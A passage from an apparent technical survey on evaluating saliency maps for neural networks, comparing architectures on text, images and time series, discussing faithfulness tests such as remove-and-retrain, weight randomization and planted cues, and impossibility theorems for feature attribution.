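Length alone does not explain the LSTM's weak result. In 2021, Ismail and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM on a slightly larger share of the same collection of reviews, with the same kind of pretrained word embeddings, and it was 88.9% accurate. The gap is too large to be explained by the difference between accuracy and F1, so the weak result is specific to that one LSTM and does not apply to LSTMs in general.

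A poorly trained model limits what its maps can show. Atanasova and colleagues used average precision to measure how well maps agreed with the words annotators had marked. A map scores 1 if it ranks all the marked words first. On reviews, a random map scored 0.079. Training raised the plain gradient's score from 0.106 to only 0.108 for the LSTM, compared with 0.090 to 0.115 for the CNN and 0.078 to 0.188 for BERT.

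The faithfulness test has the opposite problem, because it makes the weak LSTM look good. It measures the area under the curve of F1 scores as words are removed, and a smaller area counts as better. For the plain gradient on reviews, the area was 36 for the LSTM and 49 for each of the other two models. But the LSTM's F1 score starts at 0.567, so its area would be small with almost any map.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) suggests that architecture can affect how well a saliency map finds words known to be important. It planted artificial tokens that gave away the label and measured how often the top-ranked tokens were the planted ones. On SST-2, when one token gave away the label, the gradient norm had a precision of 0.99 for BERT and 0.95 for an LSTM. When the label depended on two tokens together, precision stayed at 0.99 or higher for BERT but fell to about 0.5 for the LSTM, the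 score of a map that finds only one of the two. Gradient times input did better on the LSTM, with precisions of 0.76 and 0.92 for the two kinds of pair.

### How to reduce an embedding to one score

Atanasova and colleagues also compared two ways of getting one score per word: taking the norm or the mean over the embedding's entries. For gradient times input, this choice often changed the average score more than the architecture did.

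| Model | Reviews, norm | Reviews, mean | Tweets, norm | Tweets, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.759 | 0.662 | 0.636 | 0.613 |
| LSTM | 0.685 | 0.481 | 0.693 | 0.441 |
| BERT | 0.676 | 0.432 | 0.754 | 0.307 |

BERT has the best score on tweets with the norm and by far the worst with the mean. A researcher who used only the mean would conclude that gradient times input works on CNNs and fails on transformers.

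The researchers suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words, but cancellation between positive and negative products is probably the larger problem. The plain gradient changed much less, which would make sense if the software took absolute values before averaging, as common implementations do.

The mean did better than the norm on one property, how well the scores predict the model's confidence. On reviews, the CNN's prediction error was 0.071 with the mean and 0.130 with the norm. The mean keeps the sign, so it can show how far the evidence for one class outweighs the evidence for another.

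Signed scores also produced an odd result for the CNN on tweets. Occlusion, LIME, averaged gradient times input and Shapley value sampling were all much better than chance at ranking the annotators' words highly. Yet deleting words in the order these methods gave hurt the model less than deleting them at random. The areas under the curve were between 61 and 66, against 56 for a random order. Atanasova and colleagues do not explain this, but a mix-up of signs is one possibility.

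### Measurements and guesses about size

Gradient-based methods had the best or second-best average for all nine combinations of model and dataset. The CNN had the best faithfulness scores for seven of nine methods. Atanasova and colleagues conjecture that explanation methods work better on small, simple networks than on large, complex ones such as BERT.

Their experiment could not test this. BERT has 110 million parameters, but it also uses attention and was pretrained on a large body of text, while the CNN and LSTM started with only pretrained embeddings. Any of these differences could affect the maps.

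Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, compared four sizes of one architecture, DeBERTaV3, a relative of BERT. Larger models performed better, but their LIME maps did not agree more with human explanations. This also casts doubt on another suggestion by Atanasova and colleagues, that more accurate models agree more with people. Their own results on tweets don't support it either, since the CNN's plain gradient had an average precision of 0.815 and BERT's best method reached 0.774.

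### Recordings with known signals

Synthetic data can remove the problem of the badly trained model. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) extended their 2019 box experiments to noise recordings with 50 features and 50 time steps. They again marked the class by adding or subtracting 1 in certain cells. These cells formed a box in the middle, a box that moved between recordings, or a narrow band covering a few time steps or a few features. In some layouts, the position of the cells determined the class, rather than the sign of the change. Ten layouts and seven kinds of noise gave 70 datasets.

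The researchers compared an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network. The convolutional network's filters slide along the time axis and cover all the features at each step. The researchers applied ten saliency methods and reported results only for models with accuracy above 95%.

To test a map, they replaced its highest-scoring cells with fresh noise from the process that had generated the recording. The altered recordings therefore still resembled the training data. They also calculated two measures from the saliency values:

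precision = saliency on highlighted signal cells / saliency on all highlighted cells

recall = saliency on highlighted signal cells / saliency on all signal cells

Architecture had the largest effect on both measures, and no saliency method was clearly best across the networks. For the LSTM, masking cells in the order of a map reduced accuracy hardly any faster than masking at random. For the temporal convolutional network, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad reduced it fastest. But the methods with the steepest accuracy drops often had the lowest precision and recall.

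High accuracy does not guarantee that a network used all the signal cells, or only those cells. In the middle-box layout, 900 of the 2,500 cells contain the signal. With independent Gaussian noise, a network could add up only nine signal cells and be right 99.9% of the time. A faithful map of that network would have very low recall. A network could also add up all 2,500 cells. The signal would contribute 900 or −900, and the noise would have a standard deviation of only 50, so the network would almost never be wrong. A faithful map of this network would be uniform and have poor precision.

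The benchmark therefore shows that architecture strongly affects how well maps recover the signal, but it doesn't always show why. Some of the networks may actually have relied on noise cells. A researcher could test this by replacing only the noise in a recording and measuring how much the class score changes.

### The right time step but the wrong features

Many maps highlighted the correct time steps but not the correct features within them. When one feature scored high at a time step, nearly all the other features at that step did too, whatever their values.

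Ismail and colleagues then gave the same recordings to an ordinary image-style CNN, whose filters slide along both axes. Its maps separated the signal from the noise features, but those of the temporal network did not. They also reshaped images of handwritten digits into series. The temporal network's maps were clear when a digit was split into 784 steps of one pixel each, but harder to interpret when each step held two pixels or a whole row of 28.

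The researchers leave the exact mechanism open, but a likely explanation lies in the network's first layer. Suppose one of its units gives two features the weights 1 and 0.8. If the score's derivative with respect to this unit is 0.5 at an important time step, the features' gradients are 0.5 and 0.4. If it is 0.01 at an unimportant step, they are 0.01 and 0.008. The gradient separates the steps well but barely separates the features, because the unit uses the same weights at every step. When the signal moves from one group of features to another, the network needs sizeable weights for all of them.

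LSTMs and transformers process the features of a time step in a similar way. But a filter in an image-style CNN covers only a few neighbouring features, so its ReLU can block the gradient to one part of a time step and let it through to another. Multiplying the gradient by the input would help only a little in this benchmark, because with Gaussian noise the average absolute value is about 1.2 in a signal cell and 0.8 in a noise cell.

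Ismail and colleagues warn against treating every time series as an image, because accuracy often falls and the input becomes larger. The result is still good evidence about architecture, since both networks learned from the same recordings. It does not show whether the image-style network has better maps of the same computation or performs a different computation that is easier to map.

This problem matters less for text. Each word is one time step and its embedding entries are the features, but a reader needs only one score per word. A map that cannot separate the entries may still rank the words correctly, so maps of LSTMs can be useful for film reviews even though they did poorly in this benchmark.

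Saliency results still differ between newer models. *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025) reports that integrated gradients identified the important features well for one forecasting model, iTransformer, but poorly for another, TimeMixer. Sometimes a unit other than the time step or feature is more suitable. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) calculated integrated gradients for frequencies to explain a model that estimates heart rate from a wearable device.

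### Scoring time and features separately

Since the maps were better at finding time steps than features, Ismail and colleagues proposed a two-step correction called temporal saliency rescaling. It works with any existing saliency method:

1. Blank one time step, recompute the whole map and add up the absolute changes. The total is that step's time score. Repeat for every step.
2. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, blank one feature at a time and add up the changes in the map in the same way. The total is the feature score.
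3. Multiply the two scores to get the cell's importance. Cells in the other time steps get zero.

If blanking a step changes the map by a total of 8, and blanking features A and B separately at that step changes it by 3 and 0.5, then A's score is 8 × 3 = 24 and B's is 8 × 0.5 = 4. The method resembles occlusion, but it measures the change in the map rather than in the class score.

The table shows results for the temporal convolutional network. DeepSHAP compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a set of baselines. The accuracy area measures how accurate the model remains under masking, so lower is better.

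| Method | Middle box: precision, recall | Middle box: accuracy area | Moving box: precision, recall | Moving box: accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.328, 0.457 | 64.90 | 0.229, 0.394 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300, 0.451 | 64.00 | 0.247, 0.395 | 92.90 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344, 0.452 | 68.30 | 0.288, 0.435 | 94.05 |
| Plain gradient, rescaled | 0.381, 0.471 | 62.20 | 0.326, 0.456 | 84.00 |

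The improvement is modest on the middle box and larger on the moving box, where the accuracy area supports it without relying on the known signal cells. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad, probably because SmoothGrad's random noise changes the map even when nothing important is missing.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. If a tenth of the 50 time steps pass the threshold, one explanation requires about 300 maps. A faster version blanks each time step once and each feature once across the whole recording, which takes 100 maps. But because it multiplies the two scores, it can't represent some patterns. If feature A matters only at step 1 and feature B only at step 2, it also highlights A at step 2 and B at step 1. This error doesn't show up on the benchmark because the signals there are rectangular.

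Both the rescaling correction and the benchmark's design appear in later work. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025), a study of lung scans, describes the rescaling as a way to adapt integrated gradients to time series. *xaitimesynth* (2026) introduces a Python package for testing saliency methods on synthetic series with known answers.

### Does saliency-guided training close the gap?

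The 2021 study by Ismail and colleagues applied saliency-guided training to the same four architectures. The training loss adds a penalty for changes in the output when the low-gradient inputs are masked:

loss = classification loss + λ × KL(output for the full input ‖ output for the masked input)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weight λ was 1 in all the experiments. With both kinds of training, the networks were 99% or 100% accurate on the test recordings, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the differences in their maps. The table gives each map's precision minus that of a random map, averaged over ten layouts.

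| Network | Plain gradient: ordinary, guided | Integrated gradients: ordinary, guided |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113, −0.119 | −0.083, −0.024 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060, 0.118 | 0.188, 0.245 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106, 0.168 | 0.233, 0.291 |
| Transformer | −0.054, −0.062 | 0.061, 0.044 |

Guided training helped the temporal network and the LSTM with input-cell attention, but it did not change the ranking of the architectures or improve the transformer's precision with either method.

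Comparing the two LSTMs best isolates the effect of architecture, because they differ in one component, were trained on the same recordings and were almost equally accurate. Their precision with integrated gradients still differs by 0.271 under ordinary training. Vanishing saliency probably explains much of this difference. The ordinary LSTM's plain gradient did worst on the middle box, at 0.280 below random. The last time steps in that layout contain only noise, so a map biased towards them would score below random.

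The transformer's poor results are harder to explain, because its gradients have a short path to every time step. These results also conflict with BERT's good results on text. The transformers in this benchmark learned from only 1,000 recordings per layout, whereas BERT had extensive pretraining, so the benchmark is a weak basis for judging transformers in general.

On film reviews, where Ismail and colleagues tested only an LSTM, guided training also made the highlighted words more sufficient for the model's prediction. When the model saw only the words highlighted by the plain gradient, its confidence fell by an average of 0.013 after guided training and 0.042 after ordinary training. With random words, it fell by 0.294. With guided training, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.8%. Guided training is slower, taking 75 seconds instead of 24 for each pass through a set of small photographs.

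### Small networks and logical rules

Logical rules define more exactly which inputs a correct answer requires. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small CNNs with two residual blocks and two-layer transformers on rules built from AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of its inputs is true). Some other inputs had no effect on the answer. The researchers generated every possible combination of inputs and based their main results on networks that reached 100% accuracy.

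The rule determines which inputs a map should highlight. If an AND is true, all its inputs are necessary. If it is false, one false input is enough to prove it, so a map may highlight any of the false inputs. For OR, all inputs are necessary when the result is false, and any one true input is enough when it is true. A map failed on an example if at least one necessary input did not score above the highest-scoring irrelevant input.

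None of the 14 methods passed consistently. Integrated gradients failed on 25% of examples, the lowest rate, while attention weights failed on 35% and Grad-CAM on 49%. XOR was difficult for every method, probably because the effect of one input reverses when the other changes.

Schwenke and Atzmueller then blanked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant one and trained new networks on what remained. These networks were more accurate than the remaining values could logically justify, by 22 percentage points for integrated gradients and 54 for Grad-CAM++. Informed guessing explains part of the gap, but the pattern of blanks also revealed information. For example, if blanking leaves both inputs of a true AND but only one input of a false AND, a network can get the answer by counting the blanks.

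The study provides little evidence about the effect of architecture, although it used both CNNs and transformers. Its main results combine the two, and several methods apply to only one of them. For example, attention weights failed less often than Grad-CAM, but they exist only in the transformers, so the difference could come from the method or from the network.

Even when a network is perfectly accurate, there is some doubt about what a correct map would show, because an irrelevant input can slightly shift the network's continuous output without changing its answer. Suppose the output for "true" is 4.0 with an irrelevant input on and 3.8 with it off. That input has no importance under the rule, but a faithful map of the network should give it a small score.

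## How can a map be tested, and does the test suit both text and images?

Researchers test saliency maps by removing the inputs that a map ranks highest, replacing the network's weights with random ones, planting a cue whose importance they know, or comparing the map with human annotations. They first used most of these tests on photographs, and the results can mean something different for sentences.

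### Removing pixels and removing words

A deletion test removes inputs in the order given by the map and measures how fast the class score falls. As with occlusion, the score can fall because evidence is missing or because the altered input is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated the two effects in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%, so more than four-fifths of the original fall came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

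Deleting a word can also leave an unfamiliar fragment, such as "the plot is", but sometimes it leaves an ordinary sentence with a different meaning. Suppose a classifier's score for "positive" is 1 for "the plot is not dull", −3 for "the plot is dull" and 0 for "the plot is". Removing "not" lowers the score by 4, and then removing "dull" raises it by 3. The drop of 4 correctly shows that the classifier uses "not", but it measures the difference between the scores of two opposite reviews, and removing both words lowers the score by only 1. Photographs rarely have this problem, because covering part of an object does not usually make it look like a different one.

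Replacing a word with a special token avoids some of these accidental sentences, but the choice of token affects the quality of the map. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* compared three ways of hiding words for LIME. With BERT, the "unknown" token usually gave better maps than the mask token, and deleting the words gave the worst maps on average. The paper suggests this is because the unknown token appears while BERT is being trained on the sentiment task, but the mask token does not.

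Image tests have similar settings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists the size of the removed patches, the value that replaces them, and whether the test follows the predicted class or the correct one.

The model's confidence before deletion also affects the test result, as with the poorly trained LSTM whose maps seemed the most faithful in the comparison by Atanasova and colleagues. To avoid this problem, *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) groups detections by that confidence and compares maps only within a group.

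### Training a new network on what remains

Hooker and colleagues test saliency methods with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR uses a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains five new networks on the modified training images. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the saliency method has found informative pixels.

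They first tried it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

On photographs from ImageNet and from collections of bird and food pictures, the best-known methods (the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. They did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the network. SmoothGrad did not help, but VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them were far better than random.

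Squaring the scores, without any averaging, raised the three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring does not change the order of positive scores, so the original rankings presumably used signed scores and placed strong evidence against a class last. Ranking by signed scores may therefore explain part of the poor result.

ROAR also favours blurry maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing up to 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, while removing those chosen by Grad-CAM reduced it much sooner. The paper's own method matched Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that such a gain is suspicious, because processing a finished map without using the model or the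 data often improved the ROAR score even though it cannot add information about the model.

This probably happens because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If a map marks scattered pixels on a dog's face for removal, a new network can still recognise the face from the pixels in between, but a blurry map marks the whole face.

The test is also flawed because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a method always blanks a long horizontal strip in pictures of airliners, a new network can learn to identify airliners by the strip. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits this discovery to ROAD, a variant that fills in the missing pixels and does not retrain the network. Song and colleagues found the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well. The 2026 paper's test, for video, regenerates the input without the selected content and compares the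 effect with that of deleting the same amount of content at random.

Retraining measures how much information about the class remains in the data, but the original network may have relied on different information.

### Retraining on text

Redundancy is stronger in text. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so a new network trained on the masked text can still classify the sentiment correctly. ROAR then cannot show that the map was faithful, even if it was.

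Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, recompute the map after each round of masking. They mask the top 10% of tokens, train a new model, use it to make new maps, then mask the next 10%, and so on. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly, so that it is masked next. On the artificial data from the original ROAR paper, this recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, unlike ordinary ROAR.

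The researchers scored each method by the area between its performance curve and the curve for random masking. A score of 0 means the method is no better than random, and 100 means performance falls immediately to the level it reaches when every token is masked. The table gives the scores for a bidirectional LSTM with attention pooling and for RoBERTa on two sentiment datasets and on natural language inference. They did not test RoBERTa's attention weights because there is no single standard way to combine its heads.

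| Method | IMDB: LSTM, RoBERTa | SST: LSTM, RoBERTa | Inference: LSTM, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 29.8, – | 15.7, – | 36.5, – |
| Plain gradient | 3.1, 25.4 | 7.6, 26.1 | 18.7, 50.7 |
| Gradient times input | 28.4, 16.9 | 28.0, 18.6 | −10.7, 41.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.5, 35.1 | 37.8, 32.9 | −13.9, 56.7 |

Integrated gradients has the highest score in all four sentiment columns, although its lead over attention on IMDB is within the margin of error. On inference it is the best method for RoBERTa and worse than random for the LSTM. It is the worst method for RoBERTa on all three of the study's artificial question-answering tasks, scoring −27.9 on the hardest. The plain gradient is hardly better than random for the LSTM on IMDB, but useful for RoBERTa.

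Their plain gradient is unusual because they differentiate with respect to a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The gradient's norm therefore also depends on the embeddings of words that are not in the sentence.

Attention weights did better in this retraining test than in most earlier studies. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that words that get high attention weights in an LSTM are useful to another model. Retraining also measures how useful words are to another model, so the result is weaker evidence that the LSTM itself relied on them.

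Masking text can also reveal the label. If a method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains indicates a positive review. RoBERTa's performance on the hardest question-answering task rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. They also note that the test measures how faithful a method is for a type of model rather than for one trained copy, and that the repeated training it requires is difficult with large language models.

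### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers, block by block from output to input, and compared each new map with the original. They ran the same test on smaller networks that classify digits and clothes.

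The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed, even with no trained weights left, and looked much like the output of an edge detector.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs became random almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero. The outline remains because these methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the shape of a digit on a black background appears in the map of any network.

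In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network's map for a digit should differ from a normally trained network's map. The plain gradient map again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One of the usual measures of similarity between maps A and B, SSIM, contains this factor:

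(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the method appears to pass, which favors the noisy plain gradient.

Giving some layers random weights can change a network less than one might expect. In a ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the class scores remained correlated with the original ones after certain layers were randomized, so a faithful map should stay similar too. And if the lower layers ignore part of an image, such as a patch of grass, randomizing the layers above them cannot make the network respond to it.

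The occlusion test, which replaced patches of the image with a blurred copy, almost reversed the ranking. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

The choice of images also affects the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and a correct method would then give similar maps for both.

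The test is therefore most useful for ruling out a method whose map stays much the same when the weights are randomized throughout the network, and does so on several tasks. Researchers still use it this way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a modified vision transformer and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomizing the weights.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the check to text. A sentence has no edges for a map to trace, but the gradient is still multiplied by the input. Even if the gradient at every word is random, a word whose embedding has a large norm tends to get a larger product than a word whose embedding has a small one. The ranking of words by absolute score could therefore partly survive until the embeddings are randomized, which happens last when randomization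 starts at the output. Comparing signed maps should reveal the change much earlier, as it did for images.

### Planting a cue

A planted cue gives the researcher a known answer to check a map against. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* opens with an example of why this is needed. For the same sentence and the same BERT model, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a score in between. A developer who suspected the model of relying on names could not tell which map to believe.

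The researchers inserted their artificial tokens at random positions in reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, and the new examples made each training set 20% larger. They used three kinds of cue:

- One token decides the label.
- One token decides the label, but only if a second special token is also present.
- Two tokens are present, and their order decides the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the cues by testing them on reviews that all contained a cue and had no other words that could help with classification. The models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time, as expected from guessing.

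The previous section gave some results for SST-2. The table shows precision on the longer IMDB reviews. Precision here is the share of the top one or two words that belong to the cue.

| Method | LSTM: one token, with context, ordered pair | BERT: one token, with context, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (norm) | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 |
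| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99, 0.67, 0.80 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 1.00, 0.71, 0.79 | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 |

The special token is "unknown" for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT. Every method finds a single token for the LSTM, so the choice of method would not seem to matter from that test alone. When a second token is added, gradient times input falls to 0.35 in one case and is the best method in the other. For BERT, the plain gradient is best or tied for best throughout. Results also depend on the data. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, the plain gradient found the LSTM's single token only 37% of the time.

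On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline has exactly the same precision as gradient times input for all nine combinations of cue and dataset, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. Layer normalisation would explain the match if the software took gradients with respect to the summed embeddings before BERT's first normalisation, because every point on the path from the baseline to the input would then give nearly the same map at a different scale. With the mask token as its baseline, integrated gradients no longer matches gradient times input, and its precision on single tokens rises from 0.59 to 0.99.

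Madsen and colleagues consider planted cues the most valid of the other tests they review, but they caution that a model may behave quite differently on a review with an artificial cue than on an ordinary one. An artificial token that determines the label is also much simpler than the mixture of evidence in a real review.

Yona and Greenfeld built comparable tasks for images. In one, each picture shows two objects side by side, one from a group of five classes that includes espresso and one from a second group of five that includes baboon. The label depends only on the object from the first group. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pictures to about 77% accuracy. In the published examples, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlight the espresso and leave the baboon blank, while an untrained network's maps cover both objects.

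Guided backpropagation thus passes a test with a known answer, although it failed the test with random weights. The evidence is weaker than for text, because Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye and did not calculate precision. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made the correct answer more certain by building a network that could not use the bottom of the picture, and most variants of Grad-CAM failed that test.

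A text cue is easier to score than an image cue because it consists of one or two whole tokens. In an image of a cup, a map can highlight the rim, the contents or the shadow, and someone has to decide which pixels count as correct.

### Agreement with people

Benchmarks often score maps against human annotations, which are rectangles or outlines around objects in images and marked words in text.

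Such scores measure plausibility, so they give low marks to the maps that a developer most needs to see, those that reveal shortcuts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* describes earlier work in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". An annotator asked to justify the label might mark "tedious" and "badly acted", but a faithful map would mark the rating. The paper cites similar cases for images, in which a classifier recognised aeroplanes by the border of the picture and horses by a watermark.

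Human annotations are more useful for testing a map when the task forces the network to use what people marked, as in the picture pairs. In ordinary data, a low score could mean that the map is inaccurate or that the network relies on the wrong features, and a second test is needed to tell which.

### A proof that some maps can mislead

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a reader can infer from a map how the model would respond to a change in one feature. Their theorem covers methods with completeness (scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

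Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added.

Two models can give a single feature the same score but respond differently to a small change in it. For example, let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. One model is f(x) = x. The other, g, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs change from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x from 1 raises f and lowers g, so the score can't be used to tell the two models apart.

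The theorem makes this general. Suppose the reader uses the score to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the input. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second kind when it is present, and specificity is the probability of correctly ruling it out when it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the reader has no guarantee of doing better than chance.

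The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient gives the correct answer for small enough changes. It has no such guarantee for larger changes, so a method the theorem does not cover can still be unreliable. Relevance propagation also falls outside the formal definition, because its scores can depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself.

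A worst case might never occur in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well saliency methods could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

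The image result is narrow. Each question was about changing one pixel by up to 10% of its range, and few people use a saliency map to learn the effect of such a change.

For text, the theorem applies directly to the entries of an embedding, which vary continuously, but not to whole words, which are discrete. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values and to groups of features.

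Later papers differ on which part of the problem is fundamental. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) questions the usual axioms and shows that methods satisfying them tend to produce similar scores. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and recommends scoring groups instead. In text, a phrase such as "not good" is a natural group.

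*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features carry nearly the same information. The proof relies only on the fact that equally good models can rank such features differently. Neighbouring pixels in an image and repeated opinions in a review are likely examples of such features.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two maps is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Bilodeau and colleagues more practically suggest stating the question precisely and then querying the model. They calculate that a test using about 20,000 runs of a smooth model would detect an effect from a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A question about words can take far fewer runs. To check whether a sentiment classifier relies on a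 director's name, a developer can replace the name with another and compare the two scores.
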